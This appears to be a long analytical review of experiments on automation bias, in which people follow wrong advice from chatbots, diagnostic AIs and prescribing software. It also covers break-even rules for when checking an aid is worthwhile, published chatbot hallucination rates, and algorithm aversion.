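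The objection applies less directly to omission errors, because an aid that fails to mark a cancer has not given false information. People may rely on another person's silence in the same way. The two-person crews in Skitka's simulator, for example, missed about as many unannounced events as students flying alone. But an experiment that only changes the name on written advice can't test whether people rely on silence.

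### Experts doing their own kind of task

Much of the research on automation bias uses people with no expertise, which may exaggerate the effect. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found much weaker evidence of automation bias among experts doing their own kind of task than among online workers. Two of the studies that found automation bias recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them unfamiliar work, such as asking medical students to label articles by topic.

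The survey attributes this pattern mainly to motivation. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, and accepting the AI's answer saves time with little downside for them. A doctor testing a tool for use on real patients has a reason to check it. However, the experts differed from the online workers in both knowledge and motivation, so either or both could explain the pattern. The tasks also differed. Many of the studies with clear evidence asked people to predict an uncertain future event, and people tend to rely on an AI more when a task is difficult.

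The experiments with radiologists don't fit the pattern well. Reading mammograms is part of a radiologist's own work, yet Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced readers still rated more than half of the images wrongly after a wrong suggestion, and the British screening readers missed 32 percentage points more of the cancers that the AI had overlooked. One possible reason is that the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, which gave automation bias more chances to appear than an experiment with few errors would. The radiologists may also have been less motivated than in a clinic, because no patient depended on their readings.

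## Wrong answers from language models

The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial received ready-made recommendations with planted errors, but most chatbot users decide for themselves when to ask. Unlike a prescribing alert or a mark on a mammogram, a chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, in fluent prose and usually with reasons. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the researcher Steven Shaw contrasts this with a human expert, who knows one field and isn't always available. Shaw adds that a chatbot's answers show few signs of doubt.

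People choose when to consult a chatbot, so the harm from its wrong answers depends on how often they consult it and how often they follow its answers.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured both in three experiments with 1,372 people, including a small online repeat of the first experiment. Participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question suggests a quick answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

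Participants with access to the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had a chat window beside each puzzle and could use it as much or as little as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory, where 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not:

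| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Puzzles on which participants used the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Chatbot's answer followed, when they used it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

Right answers raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points, and wrong answers lowered it by 14.3. The 14.3-point drop is a true excess error because Shaw and Nave randomly assigned people to the two groups and gave everyone the same puzzles.

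### Why an 80% follow rate adds only 14 points

When participants asked the chatbot for an answer and got a wrong one, they followed it four times out of five. The wrong answers added only 14 errors per hundred puzzles, though, because participants used the chat on only about half of the puzzles and because people without a chatbot already got 54.2% wrong.

To see how these combine, suppose that participants who didn't ask made errors at the same rate as people without a chatbot, and that participants who asked made an error whenever they followed the wrong answer. The expected error rate is then:

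(share not asking × unaided error) + (share asking × follow rate)

= 0.472 × 0.542 + 0.528 × 0.798 ≈ 0.68

The observed error rate was 68.5%. For the puzzles the chatbot got right, the same reasoning predicts an accuracy of 71.3%, close to the observed 71.0%.

Subtracting the unaided error rate leaves the excess error:

0.528 × (0.798 − 0.542) ≈ 0.135, or 13.5 points

People who didn't ask the chatbot may have been better or worse at the puzzles than those who did, despite the close match between the predicted and observed figures. The calculation also assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer found the right one. Across the three experiments, participants who consulted a wrong chatbot rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Allowing for this raises the predicted error rate to about 71%, still close to the observed rate.

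If the people who asked the chatbot would otherwise have made errors at the unaided rate, its wrong answers raised their error rate by about 26 percentage points on the puzzles where they asked. That is 56% of the largest possible increase, the same share as for missed dangers in the prescribing experiment. The chatbot's overall effect looks smaller mainly because people could choose not to ask it.

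### Confidence

Participants with the chatbot were 77.0% confident on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because if the chatbot was right on half of the puzzles, participants who had it solved about 51% correctly, compared with 46% without it. But confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy, and both groups had been overconfident to begin with. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

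That rating covered all seven puzzles at once. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately, and their confidence averaged 82.2% when the chatbot was available and 77.5% when it was not. Participants were more often right about answers they felt surer of, but their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so they could not tell from it when the chatbot had failed.

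### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second and third experiments everyone had the chatbot, except on one randomly placed puzzle that served as the unaided baseline.

The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Hurried participants were no more likely to consult the chatbot, and they followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without the limit). But when they rejected a wrong answer, they had more trouble finding the right one. They answered correctly on only 6.2% of the puzzles for which the chatbot had given them a wrong answer, about 12 percentage points less than without the limit.

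In data pooled from all the experiments, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points without the chatbot and by 11.3 points when the chatbot was wrong. So hurried people made more errors, but the chatbot's wrong answers did not add more errors than they did without the time limit. A hurried person is less likely to have a right answer that the chatbot could replace with a wrong one.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after every puzzle whether they had been right. When they asked for an answer and got a wrong one, they followed it 57.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

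Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduced people's surrender to the chatbot. That is true of the follow rate, but the excess error did not fall:

Control group: 42.4% correct alone − 30.7% with a wrong chatbot = 11.7 points

Payment and feedback: 64.2% − 45.5% = 18.7 points

Paid participants did much better with a wrong chatbot than unpaid ones did, but they did better still without any chatbot. The follow rate and the unaided error rate both fell by 22 points, so the difference between them, which determines the excess error, hardly changed. The apparent rise in excess error from 11.7 to 18.7 could easily be chance, because each participant attempted only one baseline puzzle. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

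People who trusted AI more were more likely to ask the chatbot and to follow it when it was wrong. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust had 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, while those who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds. People who enjoy effortful thinking asked less often in the first experiment. The pooled data showed that they were also better at resisting wrong answers, which was not clear from the first experiment alone. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the questionnaire measuring this enjoyment had about half the odds of copying a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle.

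As in Skitka's simulator experiment, participants answered the questions about trust afterwards, so relying on the chatbot may have shaped their answers. The intelligence result may partly reflect skill at the puzzles, since someone who has already worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can see that 10 cents is wrong.

### Whether "cognitive surrender" is something new

Shaw and Nave call their participants' behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out one's own. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one task, such as a sum to a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. They also distinguish it from automation bias, which in their view concerns specific errors of omission and commission, while surrender is a broader dependence in which deliberate thinking stops altogether.

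This contrast depends on defining automation bias by its errors. If it is defined instead as the tendency that causes those errors, it already includes copying a chatbot's answer without thinking, which is almost exactly what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias.

The experiments also don't show that participants stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender whenever someone consulted a wrong chatbot and gave its answer, which happened 73.2% of the time. But the chatbot's wrong answer was also the tempting answer to the puzzle, so a participant could have reached it alone and then asked the chatbot to check it. If people who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have made errors at the unaided rate, and always by giving the tempting answer, they would have given about two-thirds of the wrong answers they followed (54 out of 80) without it. Recording participants'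 answers before they opened the chat would show how many changed their minds.

The term does draw attention to a possibility that the usual definition leaves out. In the Wharton article, Gideon Nave says that people adopt the AI's decision as their own without recognising that they have handed it over. The rise in confidence fits this claim but doesn't establish it, because someone who thinks chatbots are good at puzzles would also feel more confident, even while knowing that the answer came from the chatbot. Researchers could test the claim by asking people afterwards which answers they had worked out themselves.

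So far, then, cognitive surrender is better understood as a proposed explanation for some automation bias than as a separate effect.

### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave scored every answer as right or wrong, but people can also admit they don't know, which is often safer than guessing. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether a chatbot makes people less willing to admit this. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total.

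All participants answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. They used Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment (1a), participants could query the model live. The later experiments used stored answers, which were available on request in experiments 1b, 2 and 3 and appeared automatically in experiment 4. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for saying "I don't know".

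| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b | No | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Without payment, people with the AI were correct about a third as often as people without it. The fall in correct answers is only part of the harm, though. In the third experiment, unpaid participants without the AI gave wrong answers to 40.5% of the questions, and those with it gave wrong answers to 87.8%. The rise of 47.3 points has two parts:

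Fewer "I don't know" answers: 31.7 − 1.7 = 30.0 points

Fewer correct answers: 27.8 − 10.5 = 17.3 points

The size of the excess error depends on whether "I don't know" counts as an error. The excess is 17 points if it does and 47 points if only wrong answers count. Counting only wrong answers gives an excess of 34 points in the second experiment and 53 in the fourth. This measure matters more where people act on what they are told. For example, a pharmacist who admits to not knowing a dose will look it up, but one who confidently states the wrong dose may harm a patient.

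Paying participants reduced this harm but did not eliminate it. When the AI was available, paid participants asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers than unpaid participants. In the third experiment, people with the AI would still lose about 36 cents on average over six questions under the researchers' payment rule, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

In the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid participants' average confidence rating rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 with the AI. Paid participants' ratings about doubled, from 37.7 to 73.5. Some of the increase may have occurred because more people said "I don't know" without the AI and gave low ratings. But this can't explain much of it, because even if all of them had reported zero confidence, the average for the remaining unpaid answers without the AI would have been only about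 36.

These increases are far larger than the 11.7 points in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. A likely reason is that people feel they know the answer to a puzzle like the bat and ball, but realize that they don't remember a detail from a film. This could also explain why Shaw and Nave's participants consulted the chatbot on only half of the puzzles, while unpaid participants in the film experiments asked for advice on roughly nine in ten questions. Showing the advice automatically made little difference, since nearly everyone was already requesting it.

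### What almost always wrong advice can show

When an adviser is usually right, people may say "I don't know" less often simply because they have learned the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using AI advice that was nearly always wrong. Their participants learned almost nothing useful from it, so the additional answers must have come from deference or a greater willingness to guess.

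The unpaid participants' results suggest that it was mostly deference. Two of the 18 stored answers match ones the researchers accepted as correct. One describes the turtle in the film *Momo* as green, and the other describes the football uniforms as white with dark blue trim. Someone who copied every answer would therefore be correct up to 11% of the time. Unpaid participants shown or offered these answers did about as well, at 7% to 11%, while similar people without the AI were correct about 28% of the time, so many must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed.

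Participants didn't know that the tool was unreliable, which weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that its unreliability rules out sensible delegation. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three models got the hardest question wrong but were often right about the others. Someone used to models like these had reason to expect a good answer. Under the payment rule, anyone who thought the AI was right more than half of the time would expect to gain by copying it. The experiments therefore show how strongly people defer, without establishing that deferring was foolish given what they believed.

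The same design limits how far the results apply to ordinary use. A chatbot that was right about most films would turn many "I don't know" answers into correct ones. Its users would also have better reason to trust it, so they might catch even fewer of its mistakes. Or they might learn which questions it handles badly, which participants had little chance to do in six questions. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether "I don't know" answers fall by as much when the advice is usually right.

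### Explanations and lay people

If a language model gives reasons for a wrong answer, people could notice that the argument is weak and reject the answer, but the reasons could also make the answer more convincing.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI's prediction, which was right for ten and wrong for two. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the prediction alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

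| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The wrong prediction alone caused most of the loss, although *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the study, emphasises the figures in the last row. Adding a written explanation increased the loss by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, and the gain by 4.8 points when it was right. The explanation seems to have made people follow the AI more in general, without helping them recognise its mistakes. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that people were also more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had explained the prediction.

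The explanations rarely invented features that weren't in the photograph. More often they cited real but ambiguous signs as evidence of cancer, such as one half of a mole not quite matching the other. A layperson can look for the sign, find it, and feel they have verified the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious explanations might mislead people less.

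### Explanations and physicians

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, whose accuracy did not fall significantly when the AI was wrong, regardless of the explanation. According to Columbia DBMI, Xu says that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced person may treat it as part of the evidence.

This is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The physicians had a harder task than the lay participants, because they had to name the disease from a photograph. Without the AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points, as the lay participants' did.

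Comparing the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task avoids the difference in difficulty. More students than physicians were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as giving correct answers only when the AI was right. But this measure confuses deference with lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of naming each disease would get two images wrong about 78% of the time (0.885²). If the AI was also wrong on those two, the physician could count as deferential despite ignoring it.

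Zewe reports that the physicians performed best when they saw a prediction without an explanation. Their gain was 8.1 points larger than with a written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Physicians seemed more deferential when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, especially if it came with a written explanation, which raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 points. But with 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, 19 points is only three or four people, and seeing the AI's answer first made no significant difference to final accuracy.

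The form of the explanation may matter as well. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each in 2026. One group worked alone, and the other three received advice from GPT-4 in different formats:

| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone, in points | Wrong diagnoses followed |
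|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with reasons | 65% for the first | 2.5 | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis, reasoned step by step | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists judge whether the advice is right. However, radiologists who read this reasoning followed wrong diagnoses just as often as those who got almost no explanation. The list stands out, and it may have made radiologists less likely to think of a diagnosis that wasn't on it.

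The formats also differed in accuracy. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, and its first diagnosis was wrong on seven when it produced a list. The errors fell on partly different cases, so some wrong diagnoses may have been more convincing than others. Spitzer and colleagues found that the step-by-step format kept its advantage after they adjusted statistically for the quality of the advice, but not when they looked only at cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. On those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list. A fairer test would show every group the same diagnoses and vary only the explanation.

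Chatbots increasingly cite sources, which should make a wrong answer easier to catch. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and judged whether each source supported it. They could then change their own answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

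In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought that none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought that at least one did.

The physicians evidently paid attention to the sources, so failing to look at them can't fully explain these errors. But the 57-point difference doesn't measure how much a citation misleads people, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers appeared to have support. Physicians who already found a wrong answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The model may also have found better-looking sources on questions where the right answer was less certain and physicians had more reason to doubt their own.

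## When relying on an imperfect aid is reasonable

Opening a patient's record or reading a chatbot's sources takes time, and with a good aid most checks find nothing wrong. A pharmacist who opened the record for every prescription would redo much of the software's work, but one who skips some checks will sometimes act on a false alert. Researchers who plant false alerts will count those cases as automation bias. Some of the errors in these experiments may therefore result from a sensible policy of accepting a few mistakes in return for saving time and having the aid's help when it is right.

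### When a check is worth its cost

A check helps only if the aid is wrong, the person notices, and noticing prevents a loss. So it is worth checking when

p × c × L > k

Here p is the chance that the aid is wrong, c is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and k is the loss incurred by checking.

Suppose a pharmacist can check the software's advice by opening a record, which takes one minute and catches 80% of the software's errors. Each missed error takes 30 minutes to fix. If the software is wrong 20% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × 30 = 4.8 minutes, well over the minute it takes. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, a check saves only 0.24 minutes on average, less than it takes. Checking breaks even when the software's error rate is 1 / (0.8 × 30) = 1/24, or about 4%.

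Better software may also make errors that are harder to catch, because its developers will probably have fixed the obvious ones first. Suppose a check reveals only 40% of the better software's errors. For 1,000 prescriptions, the figures are then:

| | Software wrong 20% of the time | Software wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 10 |
| Errors caught by checking everything | 160 | 4 |
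| Minutes spent checking everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Minutes saved by catching errors | 4,800 | 120 |
| Policy that saves more time | Check everything | Check nothing |
| Errors that remain under that policy | 40 | 10 |
| Share of wrong recommendations followed | 20% | 100% |

A sensible pharmacist using the better software follows every wrong recommendation instead of one in five, yet makes a quarter as many errors. An experiment that measured only how often pharmacists follow wrong recommendations would make the better software look much worse.

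Real users do seem to make more errors with an aid they have come to trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a finding from Lyell and Coiera's review that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. The rule predicts this result, which Kahn and colleagues call paradoxical, because a check of the more accurate aid is less likely to find an error.

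The pharmacist's policy looks much worse if an error can kill. If we value the loss at 10,000 minutes instead of 30, a check of the better software is worth 0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 40 minutes, and the pharmacist should check everything. The pharmacist spends the minute a check takes, but the patient bears most of the loss from an error, so skipping a check can be reasonable from the pharmacist's point of view and not from the patient's. In most of the experiments nobody could be harmed, so the loss was small for everyone.

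### How often current chatbots guess

To apply the rule to a chatbot, a user needs to know how often its answers are wrong. That depends on how many questions the model can answer correctly and on whether it declines to answer the others. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures both with a test of factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

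Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports how often models guess when they don't know the answer. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks that model second in factual accuracy.

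The chance p in the checking rule is the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which we can work out from the published figures. The firm's overall score, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, while declining costs nothing. For both Gemini models, the score equals the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, to within a point. If the same holds for Claude Opus 5.5, its score of 48 implies the last row of this table:

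| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |

Someone who never checks answers would get more right ones from Claude Opus 5.5 than from Gemini 4 Carbon, but also nearly four times as many wrong ones. If a check takes one minute and reveals 80% of errors, checking Claude Opus 5.5 is worthwhile when an error would waste more than about 6 minutes. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the threshold is about 17 minutes. The questions behind these figures are hard, so chatbots should be wrong less often on everyday ones.

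A model that declines also tells its user, at no cost, where to look elsewhere. A guess gives no such warning.

### When an aid is worth having

Even people who check too little may be better off with an aid than without one. Let G be the gain in accuracy when the aid is right, L the loss when it is wrong, and q the share of cases on which it is wrong. The average effect of having the aid is

(1 − q) × G − q × L

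This equals zero when q = G / (G + L), the break-even error rate. An aid that is wrong less often than this helps on average. The experiments in earlier sections give very different rates:

| Experiment | Gain when right, in points | Loss when wrong, in points | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, reasoning puzzles | 25.2 | 14.3 | 64% |
| *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, missed dangers | 40.8 | 28.7 | 59% |
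| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 5.5 | 5.3 | 51% |
| Xu and colleagues, melanoma with written explanations | 13.4 | 21.1 | 39% |
| *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, withheld safe drugs | 2.1 | 56.9 | 4% |

A chatbot that is wrong more than half of the time can still help, because people who would have failed a puzzle anyway lose nothing by copying a wrong answer. Suppose b is the unaided error rate and people copy the aid a fixed share f of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Copying then raises accuracy by f × b when the aid is right and lowers it by f × (1 − b) when the aid is wrong. The break-even error rate for the aid is therefore b, so indiscriminate copying reduces errors as long as the aid makes fewer errors than the person would alone.

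Shaw and Nave's participants got 54% of the puzzles wrong alone, so copying every answer from the aid would have given them a break-even rate of 54%. Their actual rate was 64% because they followed right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones. The students who withheld safe drugs had a break-even rate of 4%, below their unaided error rate of 7%, so they did worse than if they had copied the aid every time. False alerts changed many of their decisions, while the absence of an alert helped little because they were already nearly always right about these drugs.

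The two prescribing figures come from the same software, so neither is enough to judge it. If a missed danger and a withheld drug count as equally bad, students made 56.5 of these errors per hundred cases without alerts, 13.6 with correct alerts and 142.1 with incorrect ones. The last figure can exceed 100 because each case allowed both errors. Correct alerts therefore prevented 42.9 errors per hundred cases and incorrect ones added 85.6, which gives a break-even rate of 42.9 / (42.9 + 85.6), or 33%. The software was wrong in half of the cases in which it ran, so by this count the students would have done better without it. If a missed danger is ten times as bad as a withheld drug, the break-even rate rises to 54%, and using the software is slightly better than not using it.

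A break-even rate also applies only to the level of reliance in one experiment. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right on about half of the puzzles. If a chatbot were wrong 64% of the time, users might learn to ignore it, which would shrink both the gain and the loss. If it were wrong 2% of the time, they might follow nearly all of its advice, so each error would do more damage but errors would be far rarer.

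A way of using an aid can be better than working without it and still not be the best option. For example, a pharmacist who follows every alert may do better than one without software but worse than one who checks the patient's record before refusing a drug.

### Gains in the simulator, and a threshold

The students who missed so many events in Skitka's flight simulator still did better overall than those without an aid. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, they scored 83.03 against 71.85, a gain of 11.18. They must therefore have lost about 6.2 on the 12 events for which the aid was silent or wrong. Per event, the gain and loss were:

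Aid right: 11.18 / 88 = 12.7 points gained

Aid silent or wrong: 6.19 / 12 = 51.6 points lost

The aid would break even at a failure rate of about 20%, and it failed on 12% of events. Its true advantage was probably a little larger than five events. The unaided students' total fits the other figures only if they made no errors on the six events with wrong directives, although they got 18% of ordinary events wrong. Skitka held that commission errors are impossible without an aid, and may therefore have scored those events as error-free. If the students had made errors on them at the ordinary rate, the aid's advantage would be about six events.

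So relying on the aid helped the students, but they had no good reason to expect that it would. They estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were right, which implies a failure on about a third of events (1 − 0.81 × 0.82), well above the break-even rate. By that standard they relied on the aid too much, and they benefited because it was more reliable than they thought. However, they gave these estimates after the trials and may have trusted it more at the start.

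Some researchers have looked for a general level of reliability below which an aid does harm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* puts it at around 75%, citing work by Maltz and Shinar and by Wickens and Dixon. It also gives the threshold as a sensitivity, d′, of 1.35. Sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between an aid's average readings with and without a problem present. An aid that makes false alarms and misses equally often is right 75% of the time when d′ is 2 × 0.674, or 1.35.

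A threshold of 75% corresponds to a break-even error rate of 25%, close to the simulator's 20% but far below the 64% for puzzles. The difference is less surprising if the threshold depends on how well people do alone. If people copied the aid indiscriminately, they would break even at a 25% error rate only on a task they get right three times in four without it. The break-even rate would be higher for a task that most people fail, so no single threshold could cover both.

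According to the same paper, people may keep relying on an aid below the threshold, even when they would do better to ignore it. This is reasonable only if they overestimate the aid or are saving effort for something else.

### Whether effort explains the errors

If people take the effort of checking into account, they should check less when checking is harder. Lyell and Coiera use the term verification complexity for the mental work a check requires. Checking whether a gauge is in its red zone takes a glance, while checking a computer's reading of a heart trace takes nearly as much work as reading the trace oneself.

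The checking rule is consistent with the errors people make while busy with other tasks and with those they make in a single task that is hard to check. When people have another task, checking the gauge takes attention away from the joystick. A difficult diagnosis takes more effort to check, and the check is less likely to reveal the error. But the studies in Lyell and Coiera's review differed in many ways besides verification complexity, and the prescribing experiment varied complexity too little to be a good test.

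Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested effort in a larger experiment. They recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, though the researchers had written the figures themselves. Everyone saw ten tables and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. Half also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

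Those who had to type accepted more of the wrong figures, as the effort account predicts, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, although a regression that included other variables found no difference. Having to produce a better figure may have discouraged people from rejecting one on a vague suspicion.

This supports a narrower claim than the rule. The typing made it more work to report an error but not to look for one, so some participants may have noticed a wrong figure without reporting it. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused.

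The results are more informative about how hard errors are to catch. Participants caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. On later tables, they spent an average of 48 seconds each. With an AI that was wrong 1% of the time, the checking time for each error caught would be:

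Spelling mistakes: 48 / (0.01 × 0.82) ≈ 5,900 seconds, or 1.6 hours

Rule errors: 48 / (0.01 × 0.31) ≈ 15,500 seconds, or 4.3 hours

An AI that has stopped swapping digits but still misapplies rules would be expensive to check, and its errors would mostly get through anyway.

Checking can also do harm. One figure was right, but participants could recognise this only if they understood a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% judged it correctly. A complete version of the rule would subtract the harm done by such mistakes from the benefit of checking. When an aid is nearly always right, the harm could exceed the benefit.

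Other results fit the effort account less well. The first three AI figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the remaining seven. People weighing the chance of error should have become more suspicious after three wrong figures, if they noticed them. A bonus for accuracy made no difference either, but it was only 75 pence for the top tenth of participants, or an average of 7.5 pence per participant. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been trying their best.

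Participants who liked AI and automation more accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. About 1,200 participants had answered the attitude questions a week before the task, so the task could not have shaped their answers, as it could have in Skitka's and Shaw and Nave's studies. Liking AI in general is no evidence of how accurate this one was, so weighing the pros and cons of relying on it can't be the whole explanation. But four of the last seven AI figures were wrong, so being suspicious helped. If the AI had nearly always been right, the sceptics might have been less accurate than the others because they rejected more figures.

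### Rejecting good advice

People often reject good advice from an aid, so they don't simply do whatever it recommends. Beck and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people turned against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperformed humans overall. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

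*Dual-Task Performance Consequences* describes a milder form of the problem, in which people with a highly reliable aid do better than they would alone but worse than if they relied on it completely. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found the same with an aid that was right about 93% of the time (a sensitivity of 3). Although the aid gave an estimate of its certainty with each judgment, people combined its advice with their own judgment so poorly that their results approached those of the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled. Pairs of people working together were considerably more efficient.

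Kahn and colleagues measured both kinds of error in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had a few seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. These are the results for AI advice in the easier rounds:

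| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Algorithm aversion", share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that people rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The low rates of following wrong advice are good evidence that people do not automatically obey an AI, at least when they have already given their own answer. But the rejection rates for right advice are probably far too high, because the researchers counted anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice, even if their first answer was already right.

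Kahn and colleagues describe limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials suggests otherwise. The 702 members of the public each did five easier rounds, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice:

702 × 5 × 0.45 ≈ 1,580

The published total is 1,592, so it seems to include every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the participant agreed with that advice. So we can't tell from these figures how common algorithm aversion was.

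The advice was also right only about half the time, because Kahn and colleagues chose at random whether to make it accurate. With two possible answers, that is no better than a coin toss, so ignoring the advice was a good policy. Participants did not know this, but the cadets responded to what they were told about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of trials when told it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The public switched about equally often in both cases.

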